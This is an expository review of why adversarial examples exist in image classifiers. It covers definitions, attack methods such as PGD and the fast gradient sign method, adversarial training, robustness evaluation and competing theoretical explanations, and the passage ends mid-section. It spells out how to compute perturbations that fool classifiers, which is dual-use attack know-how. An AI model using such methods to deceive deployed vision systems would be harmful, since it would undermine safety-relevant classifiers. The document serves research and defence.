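# Why adversarial examples exist: explanations from the model, from the data and from comparison with human vision

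## What adversarial examples are and what an explanation must account for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, although a person sees no relevant difference. The input is usually an image, and the change is a small shift in the brightness of its pixels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, then a leading image-recognition network, labelled correctly, and added to each a faint pattern calculated for that photograph. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in their printed sample an ostrich, although each looks the same as the original to the eye.

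Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace attacks on machine learning to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by editing the messages. In 2013, the surprise was how small a change was enough to fool a model. Xu, Lu and Wang (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision*, still found no consensus on the cause. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) had also found none, and added that many of the proposed hypotheses fail to generalise and the rest often conflict. Limited research may be part of the reason, since *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that far fewer studies deal with causes than with attacks and defences.

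Adversarial examples also occur in speech recognition, malware detection and reinforcement learning. But most of the evidence about their causes comes from image classifiers, so an explanation that works for images needs separate evidence before it is applied to other systems.

### The formal definition

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, so a 28-by-28 picture of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection, is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. A neural network computes a score for each possible label and returns the label with the highest score. The loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, measures how badly the scores from a network with parameters $\theta$ fit the correct label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network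 gives to the correct label. It is zero when $p_y = 1$ and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches 0. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss over many labelled examples.

An attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$, using the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, as a guide. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Together, these rates give the direction in input space in which the loss rises fastest.

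Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the definition as follows, give or take notation. Let $x$ be an input that $f$ correctly labels $y$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example for $f$ at $x$ if

$$f(z) \neq y, \qquad \|z - x\| \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d .$$

The label changes, the perturbation $z - x$ stays within the budget $\epsilon$, and $z$ is still a valid image, with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1. Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed a wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation that produced it.

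The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. Two common norms are $L_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel, and $L_2$, the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. They can rank the same two perturbations in opposite order. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an $L_\infty$ size of 0.1 and an $L_2$ size of 2.8, while turning one pixel from black to white gives a size of 1 in both norms. Typical $L_\infty$ budgets are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The 255 comes from how computers store pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that digital images often record brightness in steps of 1/255 and discard anything finer, so a classifier has no good reason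 to react to a smaller change.

The formula includes no human judgement, so it assumes that no change within the budget alters what the picture shows. This holds only for small budgets. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observe that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey. Norms are a rough substitute for human perception whatever the budget, and Serban and colleagues list the choice of a better measure as an open question.

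Three geometrical terms recur in the explanations. The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the classifier's answer changes from one class to another. The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest part of that surface. If the classifier gets $x$ right and the margin is smaller than $\epsilon$, then an adversarial example lies within the budget (leaving aside the limits on pixel values), so explaining why adversarial examples exist means explaining why margins are so small. The data manifold is the region where natural inputs lie. An image made of 784 random pixel values looks like static; pictures of digits take up a very thin part of the space, and researchers usually assume that this part has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Training examples all come from the manifold, but the decision boundary runs through the whole space.

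### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

To find an adversarial example, an attacker looks for the point within the budget where the loss is highest. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, climbs towards it in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

The attack starts from the original image or from a random point within the budget. At each step it computes the input gradient at the current point, because the direction of steepest ascent changes as the image moves. It keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel moves by the same small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel that is further than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit, and returns values below 0 or above 1 to the valid range. Mądry and colleagues used 40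 steps of 0.01 on MNIST. The fast gradient sign method takes a single full-sized step, which takes less computation but gives a weaker attack. With an $L_2$ budget, the steps follow the gradient itself, and the projection shortens the whole perturbation to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label lowers the loss for that label instead of raising it for the right one.

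A network's loss has many local peaks, and PGD might easily stop at a low one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. They found that the end points lay far apart but had nearly equal losses, with no outliers, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss.

The same paper states adversarial training as a min-max problem:

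$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the current network's loss on each example. The outer minimum is training, which chooses the parameters $\theta$ that make this worst-case loss small on average. In practice the two alternate: PGD alters a batch of training images, the training step updates $\theta$ on the altered images with their correct labels, and PGD then attacks the updated network using the next batch. The method needs a large network. When Mądry and colleagues tried it on small networks that could learn the ordinary task well, the networks ended up predicting the same class for every input.

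### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried within a stated budget. It is used to estimate the share of inputs that have no adversarial example within that budget. A successful attack proves that an example exists, but a failed attack may have missed one that a better attack would find, so the estimate can be too high but not too low.

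How much the measured accuracy overstates a model's robustness depends on how thorough the attack is. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues classified 93.2% of the test images correctly under 40 steps of PGD from one starting point, and 89.3% under 100 steps from 20 starting points. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, two of them improved versions of PGD. Accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one model, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell much less, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

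Some of these failures occur when a network gives the correct label a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model with this problem. The cross-entropy version of their attack left 79.67% of the test images correctly classified, hardly below the model's 81.30% on unaltered images, while their full combination of attacks left 40.22%. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made ordinary PGD effective again. The same problem can mislead tests of explanations, because a researcher who removes a supposed cause of adversarial examples and sees robust accuracy rise may only have made the gradient useless to the attack.

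AutoAttack remains in common use, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it and calls it a popular benchmark. However, it can overestimate robustness. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) combined attacks automatically and found lower robust accuracy than the best known evaluation for 29 of 45 leading defences. Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial example exists within the budget. For one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's collection, such a proof covers 93.32% of the test images and AutoAttack leaves 93.96% correct, so the true value lies between these two figures. Proofs this tight are rare, and certification is hard to scale to large networks.

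### What any explanation has to cover

The perturbations are tiny. In the AlexNet experiment, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation rarely causes misclassification. Szegedy and colleagues tested three small MNIST networks with error rates of about 2% on clean images. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 raised the error rates to between 2.2% and 2.6%, while perturbations of about that size computed for each network raised them to 100%. Even when the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, the networks classified about half of them correctly. Training on random noise also gives little protection against adversarial perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with two types of noise, and one-step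 perturbations then produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Misclassified points therefore lie very close to ordinary inputs, but in directions that random sampling almost never finds.

Depth alone cannot be the cause of adversarial examples, because linear classifiers have them too. Szegedy and colleagues produced them for linear classifiers, for networks with hidden layers and for a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs. Fooling one linear classifier, whose weights were kept very small, took more than twice the distortion needed to fool the networks with hidden layers, but that classifier also got 20% of the clean test images wrong.

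A perturbation calculated for one model often fools another, sometimes even one trained on entirely different images. Because adversarial examples transfer in this way, their cause cannot be an accident of a single training run.

The attacker can also choose which wrong answer the model gives. A small change to a photograph of a school bus can make the model label it "ostrich", which is more surprising than "truck" because we might expect the photograph to lie near the boundary between buses and trucks. The regions of unrelated classes must therefore also come close to the same image.

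Adversarial training gives partial protection. It cut the error of Goodfellow and colleagues' network under one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%, but Mądry and colleagues found that with large perturbation budgets this one-step training gave no protection against PGD. Training against PGD itself worked better. Their CIFAR-10 network trained this way classified 45.8% of the images correctly under a 20-step attack, though its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. On MNIST the same method lost far less accuracy. An explanation must account for why adversarial training works at all, why so much vulnerability remains, and why the results depend on the data.

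Finally, adversarial examples mostly don't fool people. Goodfellow and colleagues note that people have no difficulty reading MNIST digits under perturbations large enough to make a simple classifier get nearly all of them wrong. This is partly because researchers limit perturbations to sizes that leave the picture recognisable. The comparison is also uneven, because nobody can compute an input gradient for a human observer and use it to run PGD. Even so, the gap is wide enough to need explaining.

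### Three families of explanation

Model explanations attribute adversarial examples to the classifier's near-linear response to small changes, the position of its decision boundaries, or its loss function and training method. Data explanations attribute them to the training data. The data may contain patterns that predict the label but break under small changes, there may be too few training examples, or the number of dimensions may itself make small margins hard to avoid. A third family covers other explanations, chiefly those that compare machine vision with human vision and look for the cause in their differences. A 2023 review in *ACM Computing Surveys* also groups the explanations under three perspectives.

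Other surveys organise the field differently. Xu and colleagues list four hypotheses: that adversarial examples lie in low-probability regions, that networks are too linear, that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, and that the manifold has an awkward shape. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* first separates perturbations specific to one input from those that work on many. Serban and colleagues use chronological order. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives a short, ungrouped list of possible causes, including the memorisation of training data.

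Papers classify the same explanation differently. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input rarely finds. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) puts this explanation under "data incompletion", meaning that the examples are rare cases the test data fail to cover. Xu and colleagues treat it as a separate hypothesis about where in input space the examples lie and why standard training cannot guarantee correct answers there. More data might fill the gap on the survey's view, but it is far from clear that it would on Xu and colleagues' view.

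An explanation can also belong to two families at once. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features, patterns that predict the label well on normal data but that a small perturbation can reverse. They also describe a mismatch between the geometry of the data and a notion of robustness that humans specify, so their explanation involves both the data and a comparison with people. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) restates their argument as one about "a model's sensitivity to well-generalizing features in the data", which makes the model part of the cause too. The families help organize the explanations, but evidence for one family is seldom evidence against another.

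### Existence, training and the human exception

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. One question is whether a given classifier, or every classifier that reaches a certain accuracy on certain data, must have misclassified inputs within $\epsilon$ of correctly classified ones. This is a question of geometry and probability, and how the classifier was produced doesn't matter. If the answer is yes for every classifier that accurate, no training method can reach that accuracy and avoid such inputs.

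Why training produces vulnerable classifiers is a separate question, which arises only if less vulnerable ones are possible. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with enough hidden units can in principle represent a function that stays constant around each training point, but that ordinary training does not require it to. An answer must identify what leads training to a vulnerable solution when others would fit the same examples.

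An explanation must also account for why people do not share the weakness, a question that can remain open even when the other two are answered. An argument that every classifier with high-dimensional inputs must be vulnerable has to explain why human vision is not, since the eye also takes in a great many values at once. Conversely, finding that people ignore some pattern in an image would explain why the altered picture looks unchanged to them, but not why the network came to depend on that pattern.

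## Model explanations: linear behaviour in high dimensions

Szegedy and colleagues reported that their networks classified new images well, yet every image they tried had a misclassified near-copy. They suggested that these adversarial examples lie in low-probability pockets, which a test set almost never includes but which are scattered so densely that almost every test image is close to one. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers. A number picked at random from the number line is almost certainly irrational, but there are rational numbers as close to it as you like.

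Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned this comparison into a classifier that has to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. It makes no mistakes on randomly drawn numbers, yet each one has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin then asked why a deep network would learn anything so strange. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested only that the strong non-linearity of deep networks made it possible. The comparison also can't be literally true of a network, because a network's scores change continuously with the input. If a wrong label has the strictly highest score at one point, it also has the highest score in a small region around that point.

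Szegedy and colleagues also estimated how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change. The Lipschitz constant of layer $k$ is the smallest number $L_k$ for which

$$\|\phi_k(x+r)-\phi_k(x)\| \le L_k\|r\|$$

holds for every input $x$ and every change $r$, where $\phi_k$ is the function that the layer computes. Most of AlexNet's layers multiply their input by a matrix of weights, add a constant and replace negative results with zero. Replacing negatives with zero never enlarges a difference, so $L_k$ is at most the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. These upper bounds ranged from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth. A change passes through all eight layers, so the bounds multiply, and their product is nearly 800,000 if we leave out the normalisation steps in between.

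A bound this large allows a tiny perturbation to have a huge effect, but it does not prove that such a perturbation exists. A change grows by the full product only if each layer turns it into exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. A small bound, however, would rule adversarial examples out. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes the expectation that networks with smaller Lipschitz constants will be more robust, and the considerable work on algorithms that compute these constants.

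Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the pocket explanation a year later. Linear classifiers also have adversarial examples, which non-linearity cannot explain. In the MNIST experiments of 2013, the linear classifier with the loosest limit on its weights needed an average distortion of 0.062, hardly more than the 0.058 that fooled a network with two hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues also shifted an image of a digit along one fixed direction and recorded a network's ten class scores. The scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range, whereas fine pockets should have made the label change repeatedly. If each model had its own pockets, averaging many models should have helped, but an ensemble of twelve networks still misclassified 91.1% of the images under an attack on the whole ensemble. Goodfellow and colleagues added that pockets would make it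 hard to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models.

### The linear argument

A linear classifier with two labels computes a score $w\cdot x$, where $w$ holds one weight for each pixel value, and picks the label by the sign of the score. With a perturbation $\delta$, the score becomes

$$w\cdot(x+\delta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\delta .$$

The perturbation shifts the score by $w\cdot\delta$, whatever the image shows. If the attacker may change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$, then the value numbered $i$ can contribute at most $\epsilon|w_i|$, and it does so when $\delta_i$ has the full size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $w_i$. The perturbation that raises the score most is therefore $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and it raises the score by

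$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\,\|w\|_1 = \epsilon\, m\, n ,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight. To lower the score, the attacker reverses every sign. The $L_\infty$ budget limits each pixel value separately, so extra inputs do not use it up, and the shift grows in proportion to $n$.

Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so the attack shifts the score by about 0.96. If the signs of the perturbation are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is $\epsilon \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.017. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the attack shifts the score by about 47, and random signs typically shift it by about 0.12. The attack therefore shifts the score $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as random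 noise of the same size typically does, which is 55 times for the small image and 388 times for the large one. This explains why networks are far more robust to random noise than to adversarial perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography", because the classifier responds to a faint pattern in the picture even though other patterns there are much stronger.

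The label changes only if the shift is larger than the clean score and opposite in sign. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a perturbation that exactly reverses the score of any input. It changes every pixel value by

$$\frac{2\,|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_1}$$

in the direction that works against the current label, and half that amount is enough to reach the decision boundary. So a linear classifier is vulnerable at $x$ when its clean score is small compared with the sum of its weights' sizes. With more than two labels, the attacker uses the difference between the weights for the wrong label and those for the right one. This difference is a weight vector like any other, which is why an attacker can steer a school bus to "ostrich" as well as to "truck".

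### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network has no single weight vector, but near a given image its loss is roughly linear:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

The input gradient now plays the part of $w$, and the same reasoning gives

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. It finds the exact worst perturbation within the budget for a two-class linear classifier trained by logistic regression. For a network, it works only as far as the linear approximation holds. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the approximation to hold well because engineers design networks to be nearly linear so that they are easy to train. The most common hidden unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero. In older networks,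 engineers tuned S-shaped units to stay on the nearly straight middle part of the curve.

With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, the error rate of logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A linear classifier for all ten digits got 99.9% wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. The maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several linear functions, made fewer errors (89.4%) but was more confident in them, with an average of 97.6%. A convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of rescaled CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 0.1. For GoogLeNet, a large network that classifies photographs, the paper demonstrates the attack on one picture with a budget of 0.007, about the smallest change an 8-bit image can record.

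These results are good evidence that the loss keeps rising along the initial gradient far enough to cross a decision boundary. They do not show that it rises in a straight line, because a curved loss surface would give the same results as long as the loss did not start to fall too early.

If linearity is the cause, strongly non-linear models should resist attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with radial basis function (RBF) networks, in which the score for a label is high near a learned centre $\mu$ and falls quickly in every direction. A shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the perturbed digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. On random noise, the RBF network never gave any digit a probability above one half, while the ten-digit linear classifier did so for 59.8% of the noise images and a maxout network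 for 98.35%.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that RBF networks resist adversarial examples, but their RBF network mislabelled more than half of the perturbed images. It is therefore still vulnerable by the usual definition, which counts wrong labels and ignores confidence. It also generalises poorly, because its units respond only near their centres. When they tried deeper networks with quadratic units, every model non-linear enough to resist the attack had a high training error. They concluded that models that are easy to train are easy to perturb, although the deeper networks may have failed because of the training methods available in 2014.

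### How the gradient grows with the number of inputs

The figure of 47 for the large photograph assumes that weights stay the same size as the image grows, but in real networks they shrink. A unit that adds up $d$ inputs with weights of fixed size would produce larger outputs as $d$ grew, so the standard way to initialise a network draws weights with variance $1/d$, which makes their typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected the linear argument to account for this. The worst-case shift is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of $d$ weights, each about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so it grows as $\sqrt{d}$ instead of $d$. In the worked example, the large image has 49 times as many inputs as the small one. If its weights shrink by a factor of 7, the attack shifts the score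 by about 6.7 instead of 47, and random noise has the same effect at both sizes.

This growth does not depend on the choice of norm. To first order, an attack with an $L_\infty$ budget $\epsilon$ raises the loss by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. An $L_2$ attack raises it by its budget times the gradient's Euclidean length, and that budget must grow as $\sqrt{d}$ to allow the same change per pixel. In both cases the increase is proportional to $d$ times the typical size of a gradient entry. For the increase to stay constant as images get larger, this typical size would have to shrink as $1/d$, but standard initialisation shrinks it only as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

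Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the $\sqrt{d}$ growth holds at initialisation for a wide class of ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. They found the same dependence experimentally after ordinary training and after adversarial training with PGD, but it weakened and eventually vanished as they penalised large gradients more heavily. Networks with larger average gradients were also more vulnerable, a relationship they describe as one-to-one.

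Their explanation is therefore about the classifier. They contrast it with explanations based on the geometry of the data, such as the one that *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) derives for data on a simple high-dimensional shape. In a real photograph, neighbouring pixels become more alike as the resolution rises, so higher resolution should, if anything, make classification easier.

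### Theorems on random networks

Several theorems make the linear argument rigorous for networks with random weights, which is how nearly all networks start training. The simplest case is a random linear classifier. If the entries of $w$ are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, then $|w\cdot x|$ is typically about as large as $\|x\|$, and $\|w\|$ is close to $\sqrt{d}$. The $L_2$ distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, $|w\cdot x|/\|w\|$, is therefore typically about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is roughly 1/55 of $\|x\|$. The theorems show that random networks have adversarial examples at a distance of this order, or at least at a distance that becomes negligible compared with $\|x\|$.

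Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ^2 Adversarial Perturbations*, studied fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers and Gaussian weights, in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that, for any fixed nonzero input $x$ of dimension $d$, a perturbation of size $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors, almost certainly exists that flips the sign of the output, and that following the gradient in very small steps finds it. The result holds for any distribution of inputs, even one for which some other classifier is perfectly robust.

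Their proof compares the size of the output with the size of the gradient. When the input is scaled so that $\|x\| = \sqrt{d}$, the output is very unlikely to exceed about $\sqrt{\ln d}$. The gradient at $x$ is a product of the weight matrices, with the columns for inactive units set to zero. A random matrix that maps many dimensions to far fewer still reaches every output direction with reasonable strength after losing many of its columns, so the length of the gradient stays above some constant. Moving the input a distance of order $\sqrt{\ln d}$ switches off too few active units to change this. The gradient therefore stays large along the whole path, and a move of that length takes the output past zero.

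Later papers relaxed the assumptions. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) shows that one gradient step is enough and allows wide hidden layers, as long as the width grows more slowly than exponentially in $d$. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends the result to any fixed depth under a similar limit on width, with larger constants for deeper networks. It attributes the adversarial examples to such networks behaving very much like random linear functions. It also shows that if the depth grows as a power of $d$, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function and has no adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers many other types of unit and removes the limit on width.

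Image classifiers are usually convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so their weights are far from independent. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved a matching result for these networks. They assume a fixed number of layers, widths that do not increase too much from one layer to the next, and smooth units, which excludes ReLU but includes its smooth variants. For an input with entries no larger than 1, a single gradient step of constant length flips the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95. If most entries are well away from zero, this length is again about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$.

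A slightly simplified version of their proof, with many tiny steps in place of one, rests on three facts that hold with high probability. The output at $x$ is no larger than some constant $a$, and the gradient there has length at least $C$. Anywhere within a distance of $2a/C$ from $x$, the gradient differs from its value at $x$ by at most $C/3$. It therefore has length at least $2C/3$ throughout this ball. Following it for a distance of $2a/C$ changes the output by at least

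$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3},$$

which is more than $a$, so the sign flips. The bound on the gradient's variation is a precise form of local linearity, and most of the technical work goes into showing that convolutional layers satisfy it.

### Do high dimension and linearity suffice?

*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) draws two predictions from the linear argument: every linear classifier should have adversarial examples, and more input dimensions should make the problem worse. Tanay and Griffin had already disputed both.

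They accept that the attack's effect on the score grows with the number of inputs. But the clean score is a sum over the same inputs, so it can grow just as fast, leaving the ratio between the two unchanged. To test this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, added a little noise to both versions, and trained a linear support vector machine on each. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the test digits misclassified took an $L_2$ perturbation of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The classifier was therefore no more vulnerable with 51 times as many inputs.

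Whether the clean score grows as fast as the change caused by the perturbation depends on how well the weights match the image. Suppose every pixel in a plain grey image is 0.5 and the weights are 0.01 or −0.01, as before. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and the score grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. If 55% of the weights are positive, the excess makes the score grow in proportion to $n$.

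| Inputs | Shift from the attack | Typical clean score, random weight signs | Clean score, 55% of weights positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 1.5 |
| 150,528 | 47 | 1.9 | 75 |

With random signs, the attack easily changes the label, and its advantage grows with the size of the image. The attack fails at both sizes when the match is modest but consistent. Random networks are in the first case because their weights are independent of the data. Training can move a classifier towards the second case because it favours weights whose contributions agree.

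This also helps to reconcile the result on enlarged digits with the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, in which vulnerability grew with input size after training. Tanay and Griffin strongly regularised their support vector machines, meaning that training penalised large weights, and they note that weaker regularisation would have given lower error rates. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability in networks also stops depending on dimension when gradients are penalised heavily enough. On this reading, high dimension makes it possible for a classifier to be vulnerable, and regularisation affects how vulnerable it becomes during training.

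Tanay and Griffin give a counterexample to the prediction that all linear classifiers are vulnerable. Their images are 100 by 100 pixels, which gives the classifier 10,000 inputs. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is entirely black or white. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each kind separated the two classes perfectly. Its weights were near zero on the left and nearly equal on the right. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, which changes every pixel there by half its full range. The result looks halfway between the classes to people as well. Tanay and Griffin admit that the problem is artificial, but it refutes the claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions always produces adversarial examples.

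Tanay and Griffin also doubt that linear classifiers on MNIST have the same weakness as deep networks on photographs. Fooling logistic regression took a visible perturbation that resembles an average 3 minus an average 7, while the perturbation for GoogLeNet was invisible and looked like fine-grained noise. But this comparison changes both the model and the images. On MNIST alone, Szegedy and colleagues found that linear classifiers and networks with hidden layers needed similar distortions unless the linear weights were tightly restricted, so part of the difference probably comes from the images. Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the decision boundary can tilt until it lies close to the data.

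### Curvature within the budget

Another objection is that iterative attacks such as PGD are stronger than the one-step fast gradient sign method. If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, its gradient would be the same everywhere in it. Every step of PGD would then push each pixel value in the same direction, and the attack would end at the same image that the fast gradient sign method reaches in one step. PGD also defeats networks trained against one-step attacks with large budgets. The loss must therefore curve within the budget, at least in those networks. Training may cause some of this curvature, since it can protect a network from one-step attacks by curving the loss close to the image, without moving the decision boundary further away.

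*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests linearity more directly. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its slope changes whenever a unit switches on or off. The paper computes exactly where these changes occur along a straight line through input space. An image and its fast-gradient-sign counterpart lay in different linear pieces, and the line between them crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

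That conclusion is too strong. A function made of many short linear pieces can still be nearly linear, and the linear argument only needs the gradient to stay roughly the same over a small distance. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order term predicted the damage well in their experiments, and that penalising the gradient at the clean image also gave some protection against iterative attacks. Curvature can make attacks more effective, but the gradient already accounts for much of the vulnerability.

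The linear explanation holds in a narrower form than originally claimed. Coordinated small changes add up where random ones cancel, and a network's gradient usually stays steady enough for an attacker to use it to choose which changes to coordinate. But whether a given budget is enough depends on how large the clean score is compared with the gradient, which high dimension and linearity do not determine. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) list local linearity as one of several proposed mechanisms and still describe the origins of adversarial examples as mysterious.

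### From random weights to trained networks

The theorems on random networks do not by themselves explain adversarial examples in the classifiers that people use. An untrained network's answers have nothing to do with the correct labels, so nobody expects its decision boundary to keep clear of the images. Training changes the weights to put the images on the correct side of the boundary. A trained network is therefore not a random draw, and theorems that hold for most draws of the weights may not hold for it. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* leaves open whether trained networks keep the nearly linear behaviour on which its result depends.

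There is some evidence that trained networks behave as the theorem predicts. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They scaled the images to a length of 28, which makes $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ equal to 1, and found an adversarial example within a few units for most of 1,000 images. This matches the theorem's order of magnitude, although the hidden layers all had 100 units and the theorem requires them to narrow. But the experiment was small, and a few units out of 28 is a larger change, relative to the image's length, than the perturbations that fool networks on photographs.

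Simon-Gabriel and colleagues offer a possible reason why a trained network might keep traces of its initialisation. In their trained networks, gradients on test images differed strikingly in size from gradients on training images. They suggest that training controls the gradient mainly around the training examples, and that elsewhere the network tends to return to its initial behaviour. Robustness also fell sharply when they continued training after the training loss had reached its minimum, even though test accuracy still improved slightly. Initialisation cannot explain that fall, since the fall happened late in training. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* attributes vulnerability to the statistics of the differences between a network's scores, and reports that these statistics change little during training. If so, random networks would be a better guide to trained ones than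 one would expect from their useless outputs.

A network's vulnerability at initialisation does not determine how vulnerable it will be after training. The main evidence is adversarial training, which usually starts from the same kind of random weights as ordinary training but produces networks that withstand PGD on many more images. The theorems describe networks at the start of training, and they show that training has to add robustness.

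## Model explanations: the position and shape of decision boundaries

For a linear classifier, the distance from an unperturbed image to the decision boundary is the image's score divided by the length of the weight vector, so the linear argument does not establish where the boundary lies. A boundary can separate two classes almost perfectly and still pass very close to every image.

### Boundary tilting

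Test images show only where a decision boundary crosses the data manifold. Tanay and Griffin point out that the boundary can take any course off the manifold, including one almost parallel to the data and very close to it.

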